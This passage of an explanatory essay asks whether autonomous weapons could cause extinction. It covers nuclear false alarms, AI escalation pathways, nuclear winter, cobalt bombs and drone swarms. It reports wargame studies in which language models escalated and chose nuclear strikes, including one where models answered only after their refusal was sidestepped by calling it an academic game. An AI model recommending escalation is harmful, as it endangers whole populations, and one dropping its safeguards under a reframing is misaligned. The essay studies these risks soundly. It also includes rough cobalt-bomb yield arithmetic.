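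Petrov told his superiors the alarm was false. He thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had found nothing to support its warning. He later said he had been only about half sure. Investigators concluded that sunlight had reflected off high clouds into a satellite's sensor at an angle that made it look like a rocket's flame.

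No one can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts say he did. He had no power to launch missiles. If he had reported an attack, senior officers would still have had to assess it, and the Soviet leader would have had to order a response. But he caught the mistake early. If he hadn't, the people above him would have had less time to catch it, and a duty officer would have told them the attack was real.

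What would a fully automatic system have done? That depends on what it used as its trigger:

- A system that fired whenever the warning computers reported an attack would probably have fired on all three occasions.
- If it had also required radar to confirm what the satellites reported, it would not have fired, provided that it took its data directly from the sensors. The American faults lay further along, in the computers and communication lines.
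- A system that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter does, would not have fired either, because there were none.

So the false alarms are strong evidence against automating a launch on warning, but weaker evidence against automatic triggers in general. False alarms can also happen when the sensors work correctly. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a real rocket rising off the coast of Norway. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, and Norway had notified Russia, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before the rocket's path showed that it was no threat. A second sensor would only have confirmed that the rocket was there.

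Extra safeguards don't fully solve the problem. Maas and colleagues cite normal accident theory, which holds that complicated systems will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw. Adding a fail-safe makes the system more complicated and harder to understand. It may also encourage automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine over one's own judgement. Petrov distrusted a system that was new and had known problems, but an officer who had seen it give correct warnings for ten years might have believed a false one.

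### Malware and fighting at machine speed

Machines can also cause a nuclear war in which people make the final decision. Maas and colleagues distinguish intentional escalation from three unintended kinds. Inadvertent escalation comes from wrong information. In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. Accidental escalation happens without a proper launch decision, through some combination of human and mechanical failure.

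Researchers have described six hypothetical pathways by which AI could contribute to nuclear war. A machine takes over nuclear decisions in only one of them, either by authorising launches or by drawing up target lists that nobody supervises. In the other five, AI changes what people know, how long they have to decide, or what they fear. Simple software could also do some of the same damage.

A cyberattack is the pathway most like the malware in the capacity argument. An intruder could try to make a warning centre's screens show a false attack. In 1979, test data did this by accident, and that alarm suggests that officers would take the screens seriously at first but would also check with the sensor stations. To fool them for longer, the malware would have to falsify data from several separate sources consistently. An intruder could instead try to forge a launch order, but would have to defeat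 the codes designed to prevent this. Cutting communications might be easier. Losing the link to the Kremlin would meet one of Perimeter's conditions for launch, but its sensors would still have to detect nuclear explosions.

Malware could also raise the risk of nuclear war without launching any weapons. Many military networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a state that hacked one for another purpose might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. Maas and colleagues add that such attacks are hard to detect and trace quickly. A third party could exploit this to start a war between two other states, because the victim might blame its main rival.

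A failure in peripheral systems, such as electricity grids, intelligence databases and the vehicles that transport warheads, could also spread into nuclear command. Disinformation is another pathway, because governments then find it harder to agree on what has happened during the hours when they most need to.

Fighting between conventional autonomous weapons could lead down the remaining two pathways, time pressure and the balance between nuclear forces. Suppose that two countries have armed drones facing each other at sea. A drone on one side misreads a manoeuvre and fires, the other side's drones fire back, and within minutes both countries have lost ships in a war that no human commander ordered. The military analyst Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as automated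 trading programs reacted to one another. Stock exchanges can suspend trading and cancel transactions, but two countries at war have no comparable safeguards. The drone fleets that Critch and Tsimerman imagine, with red lines written into their software, would fail in a similar way.

Such a war would turn nuclear only if it threatened something a government would risk everything to protect, such as its nuclear-armed submarines. States rely on these submarines because an enemy can't find them, so they would survive a first strike and could retaliate. Maas and colleagues suggest that cheap autonomous naval drones could track them. A country that thought it was about to lose its submarines would be under pressure to fire first, or at least threaten to. That would be true even if the drones were only there to watch, or didn't work, because deterrence depends on what each side believes the other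 can do.

These scenarios are plausible, but Maas and his colleagues assign no probabilities to them. In most of them, the machines create the emergency, and a president or general then starts the nuclear war.

### Language models as crisis leaders

Researchers have begun testing how language models, the programs behind chatbots, make such decisions. Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2024, putting five models in charge of invented countries. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some began arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

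In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had more recent models play a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was a mistake.

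At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for military targets in the disputed territory, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a model threatened a strategic strike on the other country. Threats mostly backfired, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves, including signals. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender.

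All-out nuclear war happened three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but according to Payne's main account, it picked a lesser action both times and the accident rule escalated that action to all-out war. Some of his footnotes contradict this and describe all-out war as the model's choice. The deadline seems to have strongly affected GPT-5.2's play: it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two.

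Twenty-one games is a small sample. The game also had winners and losers, which gives a player a reason to gamble at the end. A real leader doesn't have that reason, because they would have to live in the country afterwards. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so a model playing that part may have been following instructions. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

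A much larger test had less alarming results. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about a crisis or war, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

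The 1.9 per cent of single answers and the 95 per cent of games aren't directly comparable, because a long game offers many chances to escalate and each side reacts to the other. Still, the gap suggests that the set-up strongly affects the result. The models also weren't very consistent. They gave the same recommendation in all five repetitions of a crisis question only 43 per cent of the time.

The most extreme results come from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which tested nine models on a single move in a fictional conflict. Only one side had nuclear weapons, retaliation was impossible, and launching guaranteed victory. The prompt deliberately left out civilians and ethics. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese.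 Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93 per cent.

Since Touchent designed the game so that launching was always the best move, a high launch rate partly measures how well a model plays it. Several models refused to answer when he asked about a nuclear strike directly, and took part only after he presented it as an academic game. The models' sensitivity to wording is more worrying than the launch rates, because an army that tested a model in one language and with one set of instructions could be quite wrong about how it would behave in another language or with different instructions.

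None of these models controlled a weapon. The experiments are relevant to the risk of nuclear war only to the extent that governments let such models advise them, or one day decide for them. Jensen and colleagues think advice is the realistic concern, because a model can influence which options reach a leader even if the leader makes the choice.

### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had joined the United States in saying so. They signed no treaty, and the statement doesn't define human control or provide a way to verify it.

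American law is not much stricter. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress instead adopted a statement of policy, in the defence authorisation act for 2025, that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This leaves the president free to base that decision on a machine's assessment.

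By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that humans would remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their list omits Israel and North Korea. India repeated the principle at the United Nations on 19 October 2026, according to *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026).

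The same governments have been unwilling to support a United Nations demand for human control. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. The resolution demands human control and oversight of the whole command and communications system until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, notes that every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against.

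Four of the states that voted no had already promised to keep humans in control, so opposition to that principle can't fully explain their votes. The resolution goes further than their promises. It covers warning and communications as well as the decision to fire, and it urges nuclear states to publish their policies. The American government also dislikes international rules on AI in general. It said a companion resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't legally binding in any case.

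A binding treaty would still need a way to verify compliance. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a few lines of code can turn a system that advises an officer into one that acts without approval, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival read its code.

There is even less agreement on the conventional weapons that might start a flash war. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to keep talking for another two years (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Seven countries had proposed starting to negotiate rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The talks work by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result.

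## Would firing every nuclear weapon kill everyone?

Suppose a machine did fire all the world's nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 2,440 were retired and awaiting dismantling, and the other 9,745 were in military stockpiles. Armed forces had deployed 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads with missiles and aircraft and kept the rest in storage. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on ballistic missiles on high alert, and nearly all of those were Russian or American.

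These figures are estimates, and they have become harder to check. New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) gives the same total but only 3,912 deployed warheads. Kristensen and Korda worked on both counts, so the two are not independent.

An automatic system could launch only weapons that were ready to fly, and within minutes, that would be only the missiles on high alert. People would have to fetch stored warheads and mount them on delivery systems, and retired warheads would need even more work. No trigger could set off all 12,187 warheads at once, but that number is a useful upper limit.

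### Blast and fire

A nuclear explosion begins with a flash of heat that burns people and ignites buildings kilometres away. A shock wave then knocks down buildings and starts more fires in the wreckage. In a city, these fires may merge into a firestorm, a single blaze that draws in air from all sides.

The main limit on these effects is the area they cover. At Hiroshima, an explosion of about 15 kilotons started a fire that burnt roughly 13 square kilometres. If the burnt area grows in proportion to explosive power, a 100-kiloton warhead would burn about 87 square kilometres, and 12,187 of them would burn about 1.1 million square kilometres. That is slightly more than the area of Egypt and less than 1 per cent of the world's land. If the average warhead were four times as powerful, the figure would still be under 3 per cent.

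The share of people killed would be much larger than the share of land burnt, because people are concentrated in cities. But well over a billion people live in the countryside, and an attacker who had destroyed the cities would have to use a separate warhead on each small group of villages.

### Fallout

A bomb that explodes near the ground sucks up soil and debris and makes them radioactive. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, the most radioactive material falls within 24 hours, mostly downwind of the explosion, and kills people with penetrating radiation.

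Fresh fallout weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, its radiation falls to a tenth each time its age increases sevenfold. Two days after the explosion the dose rate is about a hundredth of what it was at one hour, and after two weeks it is about a thousandth. People who spend those two weeks under a thick layer of earth or concrete can survive fallout that would have killed them in the open.

A warhead also can't maximize both fire and local fallout. An explosion high above a city spreads its heat over the widest area but picks up little soil, so it leaves little local fallout. An explosion on the ground leaves much more local fallout, but its heat reaches a smaller area.

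The world has about 48 million square kilometres of cropland and pasture. The 12,187 warheads could contaminate all of it only if each covered nearly 4,000 square kilometres, with no overlap. A 100-kiloton explosion on the ground would spread a lethal dose of radiation over perhaps a few hundred square kilometres.

Finer particles rise higher and travel around the world. In a 2026 simulation of a small nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia, about 40 per cent of the long-lived radioactive material carried by soot came down in the Southern Hemisphere, according to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*. Distant places would therefore receive some fallout, but the dose would be lower because the material would be thinly spread by the time it arrived and the most intense radiation would have died away.

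Past nuclear tests give some idea of what worldwide fallout does. Between 1945 and 1980, governments exploded more than 500 weapons in the atmosphere, with a combined power of about 440 megatons. The fallout caused cancers, but it did not come close to stopping world population growth.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

Of the three effects, only nuclear winter could kill most people in countries where no bomb fell. Soot from burning cities would block sunlight, and harvests would fail. The example below follows this chain in six steps. The quantities in the first three steps are round numbers chosen to match the largest war that researchers commonly model, and those in the last three come from climate and crop simulations of that war.

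1. **Fuel burnt.** 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each burn 87 square kilometres of city. With 25 kilograms of wood, plastic, asphalt and other fuel on every square metre, each fire consumes about 2.2 million tonnes.
2. **Soot made.** If 2 per cent of the fuel turns into soot, each fire makes about 43,500 tonnes.
3. **Soot lofted.** If rain washes out a fifth and the rest reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, the fires together put about 150 million tonnes there.
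4. **Sunlight lost.** Farmland loses up to 130 watts of sunlight per square metre, or roughly three-quarters of the normal amount.
5. **Cooling.** The air over farmland becomes up to 14.8°C colder within two years. During the last ice age the world was about 5°C colder than today.
6. **Crop loss.** Three to four years after the war, the main crops yield about 90 per cent fewer calories.

The first three steps are multiplied together, so an error in any one of them affects the final result. If a tenth of the soot reached the stratosphere instead of four-fifths, the amount there would be about 19 million tonnes rather than 150 million.

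Soot can stay in the stratosphere for years, whereas rain removes it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Robock and colleagues explain in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007) that smoke might reach the stratosphere because sunlight heats the dark particles, which warm the air around them and rise further. Smoke from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere this way and stayed there for months, although it contained only 6,000 to 20,000 tonnes of soot.

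The 4,400 warheads in the example have a total power of 440 megatons, the same as all the atmospheric tests combined. Those tests caused no nuclear winter because governments carried them out over deserts, islands and open sea, where there was little to burn, and spread them over 35 years. The risk of nuclear winter depends at least as much on the amount of fuel in the target as on the power of the bomb.

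### Five billion deaths

The best-known estimate of the famine comes from Xia and colleagues (2022), whom *Extinction of the human species* cites for its highest death tolls. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model and fed the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into a crop model of maize, rice, wheat and soya. They used a third model to estimate sea fish catches. From these results they worked out how much food each country would have in the second year after the war, once it had eaten its stores.

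The smaller wars are between India and Pakistan. The largest includes attacks on Russia, the United States, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Power of each (kilotons) | Killed by the explosions | Without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
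| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These totals depend on strong assumptions about how people would behave. The first two are that all international food trade stops, and that each country gives half of its animal feed to people and the rest to livestock. The third is that within each country, as many people as possible get 1,911 calories a day, enough to stay alive and active, and everyone else gets nothing. The last column shows how many people get nothing.

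If the world divided its food equally, wasted none and gave people all the grain it feeds to livestock, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. With 150 million tonnes, equal sharing would give each person roughly 650 calories a day and everyone would slowly starve, whereas a group that kept its own harvest would survive.

Whether humanity would die out depends mostly on how many people still have food. Xia's team used 2010 populations, which totalled 6.7 billion for the countries in the study. If 5.3 billion of those people starved, about 1.4 billion would not, and even if all 360 million direct deaths came from that group, about a billion people would be left. The famine would kill about 80 per cent of humanity. To leave fewer than 1,000 people alive, something else would have to kill all but about one in a million of the survivors.

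The survivors would also be spread unevenly. In the largest war modelled, China, Russia and the United States each lose about 99 per cent of their food, while India loses about 65 per cent. Australia does best because its spring wheat grows about as well as before, or better. New Zealand, the other country often suggested as a refuge, is also only lightly affected, though both countries could expect refugees.

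Xia's team left out factors that would raise the death toll, including shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive soil and extra ultraviolet light reaching the ground through a damaged ozone layer. It also left out adaptations that could lower the toll, such as farmers switching to hardier crops and new sources of food.

### The dispute over the soot

Scientists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that so much soot would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) studied the smallest kind of war in the table, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. Earlier researchers had assumed about 5 million tonnes of high-altitude soot, but Reisner's team simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke.

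The simulated fires produced a similar amount of soot, about 3.7 million tonnes. But the vast majority of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather could remove it. Temperatures changed significantly only in the first five years, mostly in the far north, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

When the team simulated putting 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the air between 9 and 13 kilometres up, they got roughly the same climate effects as earlier researchers, so the two sides largely agree on what the soot would do once it was high enough. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) explains that they disagree about how much soot there would be and what kind of fire would burn.

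Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that the simulation by Reisner's Los Alamos team produced no firestorm because it included too little fuel. They also objected that the team had modelled an American suburb rather than a crowded South Asian city, and had simulated only the first 40 minutes of the fire. Reisner's team answered that it had run the simulation with more fuel and still found no nuclear winter.

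A third team modelled the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) and found that the cooling depended on the target. Fires in dense city centres cooled the world by 1 to 1.5°C, as ZME Science reports, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect. This suggests that each side may be right about a different kind of city. It also makes the amount of fuel in real cities, which researchers could measure, one of the most useful things to know.

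Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He argues that the laboratories have an interest in the result, because a first strike is of little use to a country that would starve after its own successful attack. This may explain why each group is suspicious of the other, but it isn't evidence of how high the smoke would rise. The third team complicates his account, because its members worked at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, and still found cooling from dense cities.

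The National Academies committee did not decide which side was right. It had access to classified work on the fires but did no modelling of its own. It judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about how bombed cities burn and how societies would respond. Nobody knows, for instance, how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how much soot rain would remove. The committee recommended that several teams simulate the same wars and compare their results.

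It also proposed smaller wars than earlier researchers had used. Its four scenarios involve 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. They assume that a country would use about half of its stockpile and keep the rest to deter others. Xia's largest war involves 4,400 warheads, more than all the world's forces had deployed in January 2026. If soot were proportional to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes. The assumption about holding weapons back applies to human commanders, whereas an automatic system would hold back only what it was designed to.

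Later work has not settled the matter. In the University of Exeter simulation of a war on the Ukrainian border, which used a different climate model, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of around 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States. The effects lasted about six years. A United Nations scientific panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

The death toll could differ by billions depending on which team is right, but this dispute matters much less for extinction. If Reisner's team is right, and its result also holds for larger wars, which its 2018 paper did not test, most of the people in the last column of the table would live. More than a billion people would still have food even if Xia's team is right.

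### Food without much sun

People could adapt by planting varieties that tolerate cold, moving farming towards the tropics, building greenhouses and gathering seaweed. Factories could make sugar from wood, or protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* calculates how such foods could make up a balanced diet in a scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot. People who lived only on sugar and starch would fall ill from lack of protein and vitamins, even if they got enough calories.

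These foods would lower the death toll only if people could produce them in time. Most countries would run out of stored food within about a year, and the factories need power, parts and trained staff. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* lists the state of industry, energy and trade after the war among its main uncertainties.

Frost-resistant crops need less industry. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* calculates which of them New Zealand could grow to feed itself, in scenarios from no nuclear winter to a severe one. It deliberately makes the problem harder by assuming that all foreign trade ends, even with Australia, and by ignoring the milk powder and frozen meat normally awaiting export.

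At 1,911 calories a day, one person eats about 200 kilograms of grain a year, so 10,000 people would need about 20,000 tonnes to survive ten dark years. A large grain ship carries about three times as much. Keeping the grain dry and defending it would be hard, but the example shows that a food shortage could kill billions of people and still be far from severe enough to kill everyone.

### Why RAND expected survivors

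The RAND team considered a launch of all 12,000-plus warheads. Vermeer gives three reasons in Scientific American why it would probably not be enough:

- People are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions to hit them all.
- Even if the attacker chose the places with the most fuel, the fires would make less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- There are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

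The asteroid comparison is the easiest to question. Scientists modelling that impact have assumed about 15 billion tonnes of soot, a hundred times as much as in the largest war above. If all 12,187 warheads burnt cities as effectively as in the earlier example, they would put about 425 million tonnes into the stratosphere, a thirty-fifth of the impact's total. The actual amount would be lower because the attacker would run out of dense cities.

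But nobody knows whether it would take as much soot as an asteroid impact produces to kill everyone. The National Academies note that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough, so a hundredth of the soot could block far more than a hundredth as much light. In *Earth in Flames*, written with Toon, Robock (2025) uses the dinosaurs' fate as a warning about nuclear winter. A war that put 425 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere would also be well outside the range that Xia's team modelled, and might cut harvests by more than 90 per cent.

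Another objection is that RAND considers each effect separately, while survivors would face cold, hunger, radiation, disease and the loss of medicine all at once. A group that could cope with any one of these might not cope with all of them. This is a good reason to expect more deaths than the famine models predict, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, because the worst effects would not all fall in the same places. Every scenario the National Academies committee drew up takes place in the Northern Hemisphere, so people in southern Australia or Chile would face the cold without the explosions and with much less fallout.

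*Extinction of the human species* also concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. An arsenal that fires itself cannot govern the survivors, so the Existential Risk Observatory's argument about unlimited time does not apply here.

### The cobalt bomb

In February 1950, the physicist Leo Szilard described on American radio a weapon that wouldn't leave these gaps. He was trying to warn the public where the hydrogen bomb might lead.

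A hydrogen bomb releases many neutrons. If its makers surround it with ordinary cobalt, some cobalt atoms absorb a neutron and become cobalt-60, which gives off penetrating radiation. Half of it decays in 5.3 years. Most ordinary fallout loses its strength within weeks, so people can stay in a shelter until it weakens. Cobalt-60 lasts long enough to drift around the world, settle everywhere and remain dangerous for decades.

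Szilard estimated that 50 tonnes of neutrons, from about 500 tonnes of heavy hydrogen, would be plenty to kill everybody. Each neutron turns one cobalt atom into an atom of cobalt-60, which weighs 60 times as much as the neutron, so 50 tonnes of neutrons would make about 3,000 tonnes of cobalt-60. Spread evenly over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, this cobalt-60 would amount to just under 6 grams per square kilometre.

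Such a thin layer would give a person in the open a dose of roughly 18 sieverts in the first year. A dose of 4 to 5 sieverts kills about half of people who receive it all at once, although the body tolerates more when the dose is spread over months. A good shelter would cut the exposure by a factor of a hundred or more, but people would have to live mostly indoors for many years while still growing food. After 53 years, a thousandth of the cobalt-60 would remain.

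Mines produce more than 200,000 tonnes of cobalt a year, so finding enough would be easy, but getting enough bombs would be harder. Making 50 tonnes of neutrons by nuclear fusion would release at least 20,000 megatons of energy. Robock and colleagues' 2007 paper implies that the world's arsenal then totalled about 5,000 megatons. Somebody would therefore have to build hydrogen bombs designed for the purpose with around four times that total yield, and more if some neutrons missed the cobalt.

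The layer would also be uneven. About three-quarters of the strontium-90, another long-lived product, from the atmospheric tests came down in the Northern Hemisphere, where most of the tests took place. Rain also brings down more fallout in wet places than in deserts. The builder could explode bombs in both hemispheres, but would still have to make enough cobalt-60 to kill people in the places that received least. If those places got a tenth of the average, the builder would need ten times more than an even layer would take, or 200,000 megatons of bombs.

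No government is known to have built a cobalt bomb. Britain put cobalt pellets in a small test bomb in Australia in 1957 to help measure its power, and did not repeat the experiment. Nothing in physics clearly rules out Szilard's weapon, and a simple timer could set it off. It therefore comes closer to satisfying the capacity argument than any existing arsenal, but that argument applies only if the means of destruction already exist.

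Russia's Poseidon torpedo would not change this, even if it carries a cobalt bomb, as unconfirmed reports claim. Some press reports give it a yield of 100 megatons, far above most estimates. Even if all of that came from fusion and every neutron struck cobalt, the weapon would make about 15 tonnes of cobalt-60. If this spread over the whole world, people in the open would receive about 0.09 sieverts in the first year. That is enough to cause many cancers, but about a fiftieth of a dose that kills quickly. Most of the cobalt-60 would probably fall near the explosion and make a stretch of coast uninhabitable.

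### One weapon or an arsenal

An ordinary warhead that launched itself would do far less. In Xia's largest India–Pakistan war, 500 warheads kill 164 million people immediately, or about 330,000 each. At that rate, killing everyone alive today would take 25,000 warheads, twice as many as exist. The true number would be much higher, because each additional warhead would kill fewer people. Doubling the 100-kiloton warheads in that war from 250 to 500 raises immediate deaths by only 29 per cent. In Xia's largest war overall, each warhead kills about 82,000 people on average.

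The soot from one burning city would not cause a famine either. The largest war would produce an average of about 34,000 tonnes of soot per warhead. That is two to six times as much as the Canadian or Australian forest fires sent into the stratosphere, and those fires had no noticeable effect on the world's harvests. It would take about 150 such city fires to produce 5 million tonnes, the smallest amount of soot in Xia's table.

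A single autonomous nuclear weapon could destroy a city and might provoke governments into firing the rest. A machine that controlled the roughly 2,100 warheads on high alert could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and, if Xia's team is right about the soot, starve billions more.

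## Could swarms of armed drones kill everyone?

A nuclear explosion kills whoever is near it, whereas a small armed drone can search for people. A swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another, might in principle find the scattered villagers who would survive a nuclear war. But each drone usually kills one person or a few, so the swarm would have to be enormous.

People who fear such swarms start from a claim about scale. An army that flies its drones by remote control needs a pilot for each one in the air. If 10,000 pilots each fly 20 missions a day, the army can launch 200,000 drones a day, however many more it has in storage. If the drones choose and attack targets without pilots, one person can release all of them at once. The number of deaths is then roughly:

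drones released × share that hit someone × deaths per hit

The size of an attack by a drone swarm no longer depends on the number of soldiers, as it does with rifles or tanks. The other factors it depends on are still limited, and people still have to build the drones, charge them and carry them within range.

### The argument over "Slaughterbots"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted the public to understand this danger. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he had written a one-page outline for the short film *Slaughterbots*, though little of it survived into the final script. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, paid for the film. In it, a fictional chief executive presents a tiny drone that recognises a face, flies up to it and fires an explosive charge into the skull.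 The drones can break a few windows, fly into the US Senate and, as Lawfare describes it, kill senators on only one side of the aisle.

Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, responded in *IEEE Spectrum* magazine in December 2017. He accepted that the technology existed but called the film "very much science fiction". The passage also appears on the website of his research institute, CNAS (2017). Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an opinion piece supporting his view, quotes the four assumptions he rejected. Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in early 2018, and a blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), reproduces much of their reply.

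Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction. Russell and his co-authors pointed to the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a 60-centimetre wingspan, which was already in mass production and had a launcher that could fire several. They argued that someone could easily use it against civilians, and that an arms race would make such weapons smaller and cheaper. They were right about mass production, since armies went on to buy drones by the million, but most of those drones are larger than the ones in the film and are flown remotely by people.

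He also called it a "farce" to suggest that people would be helpless, since the US government was working on ways to shoot down, jam and ensnare small drones, and chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. The reply compared this confidence with Britain's position in the Blitz, the German bombing of 1940 and 1941. After 40,000 bomber sorties, British countermeasures were still no more than 1.5 per cent effective. The comparison is a fair warning about how slowly defences can improve, but it is poor evidence for annihilation, because the bombers nearly always got through and still killed only about 43,000 civilians, roughly one per sortie and less than 0.1 per cent of the population.

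The other two assumptions concerned terrorists. Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade weapons away from them, although he conceded that nothing could stop people from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. He also doubted that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. Russell and his co-authors answered that the drones would probably cost less than an AK-47 rifle, and that the Islamic State's estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015 would have bought millions of them on a black market. Large attacks are hard for terrorists to coordinate because they normally take thousands of trained people, and autonomy would remove that requirement.

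Both sides were arguing about massacres. If the Islamic State had spent its whole budget on $450 drones and each had killed one person, it would have killed about 4.4 million people, or one in every 1,850 people worldwide.

### Weapons of mass destruction

Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of unmanned weapons, argued in a study for the US Air Force that armed swarms whose drones move and choose targets without human control already fit the definition of a weapon of mass destruction. In an article for the Modern War Institute at the American military academy, he says these swarms can exceed any threshold for mass casualties. He also thinks they can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers. In a talk, *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, he compares them to chemical weapons, to biological weapons that don't spread from person to person, and perhaps to small nuclear weapons.

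Classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction matters in law because existing treaties might then apply, but it matters less for extinction. The usual thresholds for such weapons are in the thousands of deaths, and a swarm can exceed any threshold only if someone builds enough drones. Kallenborn himself thinks swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not most larger nuclear weapons. He also expects them to be a poor deterrent, which gives governments one less reason to stockpile them on the scale of nuclear weapons.

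In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes the case to people whose main concern is extinction. His argument about mass killing is based on cost. If a drone costs $100, half of the drones fail, and delivery doubles the price, then each death costs $400 and 100,000 deaths cost $40 million. That is about the price of one nuclear missile, and the drones don't require a uranium plant.

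His other arguments don't require a swarm to kill everyone. A treaty on these weapons would be practice for governing much more capable AI among the same rival governments. Autonomous weapons could also make a nuclear war more likely. If they saved 100,000 soldiers but raised the chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people by one in 10,000, the added expected deaths would equal the lives saved. These seem to be his best reasons for people worried about extinction to care about autonomous weapons, and both treat the weapons as a contributor to that risk.

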